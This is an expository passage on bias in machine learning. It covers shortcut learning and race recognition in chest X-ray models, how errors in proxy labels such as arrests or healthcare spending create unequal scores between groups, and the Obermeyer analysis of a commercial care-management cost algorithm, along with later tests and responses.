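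Other shortcuts come from how researchers assemble the data. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes earlier work in which the accuracy of pneumonia detection varied substantially between hospital systems. It also describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays could rely on things that happened to accompany the disease in the data (confounding factors) instead of signs of the disease itself.

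### Recognising race in an X-ray

If a model used a patient's race as a shortcut, it would systematically affect one group, rather than whichever patients happened to have a particular scanner or a chest drain. Radiologists had widely assumed that models couldn't do this, because radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. When they tested the networks on external datasets, the area under the curve was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

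They then looked for an explanation, mostly by checking how well other information could predict race without the image:

- Body-mass index alone gave 0.55.
- Diagnoses gave at most 0.61.
- Breast density and age together gave 0.61, against 0.81 for the mammograms themselves.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65, against more than 0.95 for the chest X-rays.

The networks did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings as on the rest, so they weren't simply recognising diseases that are more common in one group. They still did well when the researchers removed information about bone density, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

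Degrading the images didn't remove the signal either. The figure stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4. The figure was 0.74 to 0.80 with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blurring. Networks did well even on images filtered so that a person could not make out any anatomy. In most cases, one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as the whole, and no single part was essential. It would therefore be hard to hide a patient's race by cropping or filtering the image.

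Some studies have found race harder to predict from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which reached only 0.66 on a set of 1,296 chest X-rays, and suggest that its training method may have lowered the figure. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they were worse at predicting race, and those predictions didn't carry over well. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting known confounders that differ between racial groups in large populations. Similar confounders, perhaps ones that nobody recorded, could also explain part of the X-ray results. The ultrasound study doesn't refute those results, though, because the two kinds of image may contain different information.

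### From recognising race to using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to find race, but a network trained to find disease might ignore it. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish proxy capacity, whether someone could reconstruct a protected attribute from the data, from proxy use, whether a stand-in for that attribute influences the predictions. They point out that an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but it doesn't follow that every system built on those photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. The same distinction applies when race can be recovered from tabular data or text.

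Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on models that diagnose disease from chest X-ray images alone. The models' accuracy differed significantly between racial and other demographic groups. In use, they would wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. These false negatives could cause patients to miss treatment. The disparities weren't simply due to a shortage of Black and female patients in the training data.

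A gap like this is consistent with a race shortcut but doesn't prove one. Suppose that in a hospital's records, 20% of white patients and 10% of Black patients have a certain diagnosis. A model that can recognise race could improve its overall accuracy by scoring Black patients a little lower. Two patients with the same faint shadow on the lung might then score 0.55 and 0.45, and with a threshold of 0.5, only the white patient would get a follow-up. But the same gap could arise without the model using race, for example if the disease tends to be earlier and fainter when Black patients have their X-rays, or if the labels are wrong because doctors have missed more of Black patients' diagnoses.

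To tell these apart, researchers would need to change the information about race in an image while leaving the signs of disease alone, and see whether the score changes. That is hard when the information about race is spread over the whole image.

Removing the shortcut at one hospital may also not be enough. In the example, a developer could adjust the model until both groups had the same false negative rate, but the right adjustment would depend on that hospital's diagnosis rates, equipment and patients. At another hospital, where the disease is equally common in both groups, the same adjustment could be too large or too small and create a new gap. This is a realistic worry because, in the ultrasound results, the links between race and what the networks detected didn't carry over well between institutions. Equal error rates at the hospital that supplied the training data are weak evidence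 about any other hospital, so each new one needs to measure them again.

### Testing for the intended property

A simple check for shortcuts is to hide the part of the image that should matter. If a model can still detect a lung disease with the lungs masked, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* tested CNNs for medical images this way and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no sign of one in the accuracy figures for glaucoma, an eye disease. That is only mildly reassuring, because a shortcut can also lie inside the region that should matter, and masking then removes it along with the signs of disease.

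A heat map colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects the model's prediction, so it can expose a model that depends on a marker in the corner. But *Mask of Truth* points out that a model can rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. A map centred on the lung, for example, doesn't show whether the model used a tumour or some trace of the scanner.

Changing one thing at a time is more informative. *RoentMod*, a tool for modifying chest X-rays, does this through counterfactual image editing. A researcher could add signs of pneumonia to a healthy patient's X-ray and check that the model's pneumonia score rises, then change the apparent scanner or remove a drain and check that the score stays the same. As with putting elephant skin on an image of a cat, the edit may alter more than the researcher intended.

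Real images can serve the same purpose if the shortcut does not predict the disease in them. For the pneumothorax model, these would be X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and of patients whose lung has recovered but who still have a drain. For the pneumonia model, they would come from a hospital where the scanner does not predict who is ill. A model that stays accurate on these images, and responds to edits as it should, is probably using signs of the disease. But researchers can only test for shortcuts they have thought of, and before these studies few radiologists would have thought to check an X-ray model for race.

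## How errors in a proxy label become differences between groups

A model that uses only sensible features can still treat groups unequally if its label is wrong in different ways for different groups. How much of the error ends up in the model's scores depends on what the error correlates with and how well the features predict group membership.

### What a model learns from an imperfect label

Suppose the hiring firm's reviews run from 0 to 100. Each review (Y) is the employee's true quality (Y*) plus an error (U), which is negative when the manager marks too low:

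Y = Y* + U

Survey researchers have long used this model to describe errors in people's answers, such as when someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two on one occasion and four on another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to machine learning labels.

A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average label among people with the same features. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so with enough data the model learns

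E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[U | X]

where E[ · | X] means the average among people with features X. The firm wants only E[Y* | X], the expected quality of someone with this CV. It also gets E[U | X], the average mistake that managers made about people with similar CVs, and nothing in the data separates the two.

### Random and systematic error

If the errors are unrelated to the features, the expected error E[U | X] is the same for everyone. Suppose managers mark two points too low on average and otherwise err at random. Three applicants with expected qualities of 70, 65 and 60 will score 68, 63 and 58. The ranking is right, but the firm would have to lower any fixed cut-off by two points. Random errors make patterns harder to find, so the firm needs more examples to average them out.

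Now suppose that managers rate people with a career break eight points too low and everyone else correctly. An applicant with an expected quality of 70 and a career break will score 62, behind an applicant with an expected quality of 65 and no break. These errors don't average out, because they all lower the ratings of people with a career break. If women take more career breaks, the model will underrate women more often than men.

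A proxy label can be right on average and still be wrong in different ways for different groups. In a 2025 lecture, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, the economist David Autor describes a health label that is too low for Black patients and too high for white patients, so the errors cancel out overall. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), errors in social science and health care often correlate with membership of a protected group.

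Chew and colleagues argue that machine learning research too often treats all disagreement between human labellers as noise. They trace errors to sources such as items that are hard to judge, the stable habits of individual labellers, and temporary conditions such as tiredness. Having more people label each item will average out the effects of tiredness, but it won't remove an error that most of them share, such as mistaking a dialect for rudeness.

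### Missed and false records

Many labels are yes or no, such as whether the police have a record of someone offending. Such a label can be wrong in two ways. Let m be the share of offenders whom the records miss, and f the share of non-offenders who have a false record. If p is the probability that a person with certain features offends, the probability of a record is

P(Y = 1 | X) = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

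If m and f are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, this is a straight line that rises with p. The scores will be too low or too high, but people who are more likely to offend will still get higher scores. If m and f differ between groups, each group has its own line, so the same score can correspond to a different chance of offending in each group.

Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups offend. The police record 30% of the offenders in the lightly policed group and 60% in the heavily policed group, with no false records. The recorded rates are then 9% (30% of 30%) and 18% (60% of 30%), so the heavily policed group appears to offend at twice the rate.

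The same distortion affects decisions about individuals. If a court detains everyone with a score above 15%, it will detain people in the heavily policed group whose true probability of offending is above 25%, but in the lightly policed group only those above 50%.

False records add to the problem. If 5% of non-offenders in the heavily policed group also have a record, even someone there who is certain not to offend will score 5%. In the lightly policed group, a person would need a 17% chance of offending to get the same score.

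### The same cut-off at different levels of need

The error can also grow with the quantity the developer cares about. Suppose each unit of health need leads to $1,000 of spending for patients with good access to care, but only $700 for patients with poor access. A health system offers extra care to everyone whose predicted spending is at least $3,500. If the predictions are perfect, patients with good access qualify at 3.5 units of need, and patients with poor access at 5. A patient with poor access and 4 units of need has predicted spending of $2,800 and doesn't qualify, even though some healthier patients with good access do.

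The shortfall for patients with poor access is $300 at one unit of need and $1,500 at five. A programme for the sickest patients therefore uses the label in the range where its error is largest.

### What the model must know about group membership

The whole gap reaches the scores only if the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the features reveal each patient's need exactly but contain no information about access. The model can then only learn the average, $850 per unit of need, and everyone qualifies at about 4.1 units. The label is as biased as before, but patients with equal need now get equal scores.

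If the model is also given postcodes, and 90% of patients have good access in some postcodes but only 10% do in others, it will predict $970 per unit of need in the well-served postcodes and $730 in the others. Patients will then qualify at 3.6 units of need in the well-served postcodes and 4.8 in the others. The predictions differ by $240 per unit, or 80% of the full $300 difference, because the probability of good access differs by 80 percentage points. The model can produce this difference without a variable for access or race.

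Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a general version of this. Imagine rewriting an application so that the applicant appears to be a man instead of a woman. If the errors in the label depend only on sex, the resulting change in the model's average score is

baseline bias + (average error for men − average error for women) × (change in the probability of being male, given the features)

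The baseline bias is the change that would occur even if the model had learned from correct labels.

Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's, each by an average of b points. The model's inputs were text embeddings of the applications, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. Changing names, pronouns and similar cues moved the estimated probability of being male by 91 percentage points, so almost all of the bias in the labels should have carried over to the model. The baseline bias was −0.67 points, slightly against men. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in men's favour. The formula matched the model's measured bias almost perfectly across the range they tried.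 At b = 2.5, there were effectively no women in the top 20% of applicants.

Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much if the features have the same errors as the label. Suppose the model's only feature were last year's spending. A patient with poor access and 4 units of need and a patient with good access and 2.8 units would both have cost $2,800, so the model would have to give them the same score.

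### Why calibration looks perfect

To check the spending model for calibration, a developer compares predicted and actual spending in each group. If the features reveal both need and access, patients predicted to cost $3,500 do cost $3,500, whichever group they belong to. The model therefore passes, even though patients with poor access are much sicker than others with the same prediction. The records model also passes, because its predictions of 9% and 18% match the rates at which records appear.

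The model without information about access fails the same test. Among patients for whom it predicts $3,500, those with good access cost about $4,118 and those with poor access about $2,882. So the model that treats patients with equal need equally fails the test, while the one that doesn't passes. A conscientious developer might respond by adding information about access, which would fix the calibration but bring back the unfairness.

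Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, observed this in a synthetic health insurance dataset of 48,784 patient-years, built to resemble real records. They trained a model to predict medical spending without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher spending than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as a feature made spending equal at the score they examined but widened the gap in chronic conditions. They treat the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health, but it may be biased too, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients' conditions more often go undiagnosed, the true gap is larger.

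Mhasawade and colleagues build their definition of bias on this result. A proxy label is biased if even the best possible model of it, using both features and group membership, gives the same score to people whose average true outcomes differ by group. When the true outcome is a cause of the proxy, as need is a cause of spending, they suggest a simpler test of whether group membership still predicts the proxy among people with the same true outcome. In the example it does, because patients with 4 units of need cost either $4,000 or $2,800 depending on their group. But making that comparison requires measuring need, which is probably a large part of why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

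### Why more data does not help

In the policing example, with 100 people in each group, the 9-point gap in recorded rates would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the developer might reasonably attribute it to chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error would be about half a point, and the developer would be almost certain of a gap in offending that doesn't exist.

Nobody can detect the error from the data, either, because very different situations produce identical records. Each row below shows the share of people who offend multiplied by the share of offenders whom the police record.

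| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups offend equally | 30% × 30% = 9% | 30% × 60% = 18% |
| The police record both groups equally | 15% × 60% = 9% | 30% × 60% = 18% |
| The lightly policed group offends more | 45% × 20% = 9% | 30% × 60% = 18% |

A model trained on the records in any of these rows would give the same scores. Those scores would be fair between the groups if the police recorded the same share of each group's offences, but not otherwise. Finding out which row is correct requires information from outside the records, such as a survey that asks people about their own offending.

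Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group doesn't solve the problem if the new labels have the same errors. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), wrongly changing positive labels to negative in one group harmed fairness more than having too few people from that group in the training data, and even weak label noise could make it better to leave the group out.

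### When a feature makes predictions worse

Developers can also add data by giving the model more features for each person. The usual view is that this can't hurt, because a good algorithm will ignore useless features. On this view, researchers should want to use even sunspots or shoe size if these predict reoffending, as the legal scholar Julian Nyarko explains in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

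In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that if the error in the label is independent of the features, using more features never makes an ideal model worse at predicting the target, Y*. The model learns E[Y* | X] plus a constant, so anything that improves its predictions of the proxy, Y, also improves those of the target. If the error depends on the features, an extra feature can improve predictions of Y while making those of Y* worse.

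Their theorem compares a simple model, which predicts Y from the features X, with a complex model, which also uses some extra features Z. Write Ŷ for the complex model's score. The difference between the two models' mean squared errors, measured against the *target*, is

error of complex − error of simple = (E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

The part in brackets is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which can't be negative. It also equals the amount by which Z spreads out the scores of people who have the same X. This spread adds to the error unless, among people with the same X, those with higher scores tend to have higher values of the target, in which case the covariance is positive. If the covariance is zero or negative, and the extra features change the scores at all, the complex model must be worse.

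The corollary turns this into a rule for a single feature that affects the score linearly. The developer should drop the feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy and the target in opposite directions, or correlates with the proxy but not with the target.

This rule is sufficient but not necessary. For a single feature of this kind, the formula implies that the feature helps only if its relationship with the target is more than half as strong as its relationship with the proxy. Suppose that, among people of the same age with the same record, living in a certain area raises the chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points. If living there raises the chance of actually offending by 6 points, including the area reduces the squared error. If the increase is only 4 points, the developer should leave the area out, even though both correlations are positive. The one-half threshold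 assumes squared error and a proxy and target measured on the same scale, so it wouldn't apply directly when the proxy is measured in dollars and the target in illnesses.

### A model of policing and neighbourhood

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small model of arrests. Z is the level of police enforcement where a person lives, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in the past and the future, and A₀ and A₁ are the arrests in each period. All of these have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The equations are

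B₀ = βZ + personal factors, and B₁ = βZ + personal factors

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + chance, and A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + chance

β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, α is the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and δ is how much the personal factors persist over time. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β.

When β = 0, neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. That person will probably also offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again. Given past arrests, neighbourhood therefore correlates positively with future arrests (the covariance is 0.31) and negatively with future behaviour (−αγδ, or −0.064).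 Because the signs are opposite, the corollary implies that neighbourhood should be left out.

The equations also give the size of the typical error (the root mean squared error) for each model:

| Model trained to predict future arrests | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Same score for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

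Adding neighbourhood to the simple model makes it better at predicting arrests, but it then predicts behaviour worse than giving everyone the same score would. The simple model isn't very useful either, because past arrests are a weak predictor of future behaviour with these settings.

Leaving out neighbourhood doesn't entirely remove its influence, because past arrests depend on it too. If two people behaved the same in the past but their neighbourhoods differ by one standard deviation in enforcement, the complex model scores the person in the more heavily policed area 0.40 higher on average, and the simple model 0.09 higher.

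As β rises, neighbourhood becomes better evidence about behaviour. With these settings, the corollary's condition holds only until β reaches about 0.09, but the simple model remains better until β reaches about 0.38. Leaving neighbourhood out can therefore give a better model even when neighbourhood has a moderate real effect on crime.

### The felony arrest data

The researchers then used records from a large US county of 25,918 cases from 2013 to 2019 in which police arrested someone for a felony and identified the person as Black or non-Hispanic white. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of previous arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest was in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate share of arrests.

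The rearrests were real, but nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of offending equal to

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (previous arrests)/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ is a function that turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is an assumption about how location relates to offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For example, a 30-year-old with two previous arrests has a 43% chance of offending outside a high-policing area. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

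For values of ρ from −2 to 2, the models identified the simulated offenders with an area under the curve of roughly 68 to 74%. The simple model was better whenever ρ was negative, and the complex model was better once ρ was sufficiently positive.

This shows that the choice of features can depend on an assumption about unrecorded crime, but not which assumption is right. ρ would be negative if location affected only the chance of arrest, as in the policing model with β = 0. But police may also concentrate on areas where people actually offend more, which would push ρ up. The researchers cite evidence that arrests and speeding tickets vary by place even for similar behaviour, but that doesn't establish the sign of ρ in this county. They also chose the effects of age and previous arrests to approximate those in the real *rearrest* data. If arrests are a biased measure of offending, those effects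 may be wrong.

### The health care data

The health care case study is stronger evidence because it includes a direct measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues had studied an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs, and the case study uses the synthetic version of their data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, and demographics (age, sex and race). The simple model used only the 128 that described current health.

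The researchers then assumed that a programme would enrol the patients with the highest scores, and counted how many of them had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tried, up to 20,000 places, the simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients than the complex model did. Past spending and demographics had helped the complex model find patients who would be expensive, and these patients were disproportionately white.

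These two models showed no trade-off between accuracy and equity. But the comparison doesn't show which predictors made the other model worse, because the simple model dropped past spending and all the demographics together. Mhasawade and colleagues' result suggests that race was at least partly responsible, since adding it to a cost model widened the gap in chronic conditions in the same synthetic data.

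Isley and colleagues found a similar pattern in the admissions data. They built a model on 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses. Adding the text embeddings made the model better at predicting the biased scores but worse at predicting the original ones.

### What must be assumed when nobody sees the target

To apply the corollary, a developer needs to know the signs of the feature's correlations with the proxy and with the target. The developer can get the first from the data but needs another source for the second.

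If the target is expensive but not impossible to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show which features help. For example, a health system could give a few thousand patients a full medical assessment and use the results to compare several models that predict cost.

If nobody can observe the target, developers can simulate it under a range of assumptions, as in the felony study. This is useful if one choice of features performs best under every plausible assumption. Otherwise, it at least shows which assumptions people would need to agree on. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, take a similar approach to testing whether a risk score is biased. They vary the assumed error in arrest records across groups and check whether the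 conclusions change. On two real criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the records could cast doubt on the conclusions.

A second proxy can also help expose a biased one, but Mhasawade and colleagues' method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and they leave open what to do when there is none. In their simulations, the unfairness looked smaller when they measured it with a noisier unbiased proxy, so a small gap on a noisy measure is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

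Each of these approaches depends on an assumption about how the records came about. A developer who leaves out neighbourhood assumes that it reflects police activity more than crime, and one who includes it assumes roughly the opposite. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend particular caution with features that have no obvious direct bearing on risk, because these often add little to predictions of the target and are more likely to make them worse.

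## Health care cost as a proxy for health need

The best-known case of a biased proxy label is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analyzed it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outside researchers rarely see for a commercial algorithm, as well as data on the patients' later health.

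### The programme and the score

The extra care was a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Such programmes are expensive, so hospitals have to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

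The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The large academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patients' records and considered whether enrolment would benefit them.

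The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than white patients at other scores.

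A count of diagnoses is a crude measure of health, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using data from earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. These measurements are valuable because they don't depend on a doctor having recorded a diagnosis, although the patient still has to come in for the test.

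The programme itself could have distorted the comparison by making high-scoring patients healthier. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

They then simulated an algorithm without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

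The 46.5% figure indicates the size of the gap, but a better algorithm probably wouldn't produce that exact figure. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sick white patient below the threshold never replaced a healthier patient above it.

### Why the predictions looked fair

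The algorithm passed the usual calibration test. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients' costs.

The scores were still unfair as a measure of health because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions.

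A developer who compared only average costs could easily have missed this. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, averaging $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they also had more chronic conditions, averaging 1.90 against 1.20.

Spending also went to different kinds of care. Black patients had more emergency visits than white patients (0.35 a year against 0.19) and higher dialysis costs, but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94) and lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery. We would expect this pattern if Black patients were getting less routine care and more treatment once an illness had become serious.

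Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The first is poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. The second is race itself, through doctors' discrimination or patients' distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data don't show how much poverty and race each contributed.

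### Training on a different label

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients, without using race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and what share of those patients were Black.

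| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar, while the Black share of the top group nearly doubled. Their description slightly overstates the similarity, because a hospital that switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions would capture about a quarter less of the total spending in its top group. But it would capture almost as much of the avoidable spending, 18.2% instead of 18.7%, and considerably more of the illness.

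Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels on claims data with a different method, estimating how many examples a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the estimates differ for the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label probably selects different kinds of patients in each group.

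The estimates differed by about 39% when total cost was the label, but the difference was not statistically significant when chronic conditions were the label. The method needed only 1,024 patients, so it could be a practical early warning. But it only tests whether the groups are alike, so a developer would still need health data to find out which group was sicker.

### How much doctors corrected

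The algorithm didn't make the final decision for most patients, so doctors could have made up for its errors. Enrolled patients accounted for 1.3% of the observations in the sample, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared that share with the shares produced by several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients get a place | Black share of those enrolled |
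|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

The random rule shows the result if doctors had followed the scores and otherwise ignored both race and health. Actual enrolment was less than one percentage point higher. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that is doubtful because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

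Enrolment depended on doctors' judgement and on other factors, such as which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. The simulations can't separate the effects of these factors from those of doctors' judgement. They suggest that a better label would have raised the Black share by about ten percentage points for the number of places the hospital actually filled, much less than the increase from 17.7% to 46.5%.

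### The case for predicting cost

Predicting cost was reasonable in several ways. The programme aimed partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Hospitals had a direct interest in these savings because all the patients in the study came under "risk-based" contracts. Such contracts make hospitals and doctors bear some of the financial risk for the cost and quality of care, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

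Cost is also convenient. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarises health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. It was also the industry's standard measure. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

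The main reply is that these programmes reduce costs mostly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Someone about to have a planned hip replacement will be expensive to treat, but a care manager can't save much of that money.

Total cost is a questionable label even for a hospital that only wants to save money. In the experiment, the top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. The avoidable-cost model also selected a larger share of Black patients, so a label closer to the programme's financial purpose would have been fairer for this hospital too.

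### The manufacturer's response

The paper didn't name the algorithm, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". The company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

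The first point would be a good defence if doctors had corrected the scores, but at this hospital they seem to have corrected very little. The second point is true. A hospital that used the scores to forecast its budget would have no label bias, because cost would be both the target and the label. The problem came from using the same scores to decide who needed care.

In a letter dated 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner called on UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

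The company had already helped to confirm the finding by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country, after Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. But if the health part of the new label was also based on chronic conditions, some of the improvement was to be expected, because the measure of bias counted those conditions too.

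The paper announced an unpaid collaboration to develop better health measures for a future version of the product. There seems to be no public account of whether the combined label was ever used.

### A cost model that passed the test

Not every model that predicts cost shows the same gap. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models sold by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. The models predict costs for people on Medicare. Black beneficiaries in the data were younger on average, so Rode and Leida compared all 135,247 of them with an equal number of white beneficiaries of similar ages.

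In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black beneficiaries averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white beneficiaries averaged 21.7. For the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoid the problem partly because they don't use a patient's past costs and make little use of past procedures, both of which can reflect access to care. This explanation is plausible and fits Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' experiment with synthetic data, where dropping past spending and demographics helped.

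But the test result may reflect the population more than the models. In the age-matched sample, Black and white beneficiaries had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), and Black beneficiaries cost slightly more ($978 a month, compared with $915). At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of conditions. So, at least by this measure, the cost label may not have been biased against Black patients in the Medicare data, which would have left little bias for a careful choice of features to remove.

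The measure also has weaknesses. Rode and Leida had no laboratory results, so they couldn't compare how severe the conditions were. They also acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed illnesses, so health could differ even where the counts are equal.

### Do risk scores still predict cost?

Some newer tools have moved away from predicting total cost. For example, the Hilltop Institute at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, worked with the state health department to develop a set of models that each predict a particular health event, such as an avoidable hospital visit (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models*). As of January 2026, the models covered about 1.4 million people in the state's main Medicaid programme, which is public insurance for people on low incomes, and about 700,000 on Medicare.

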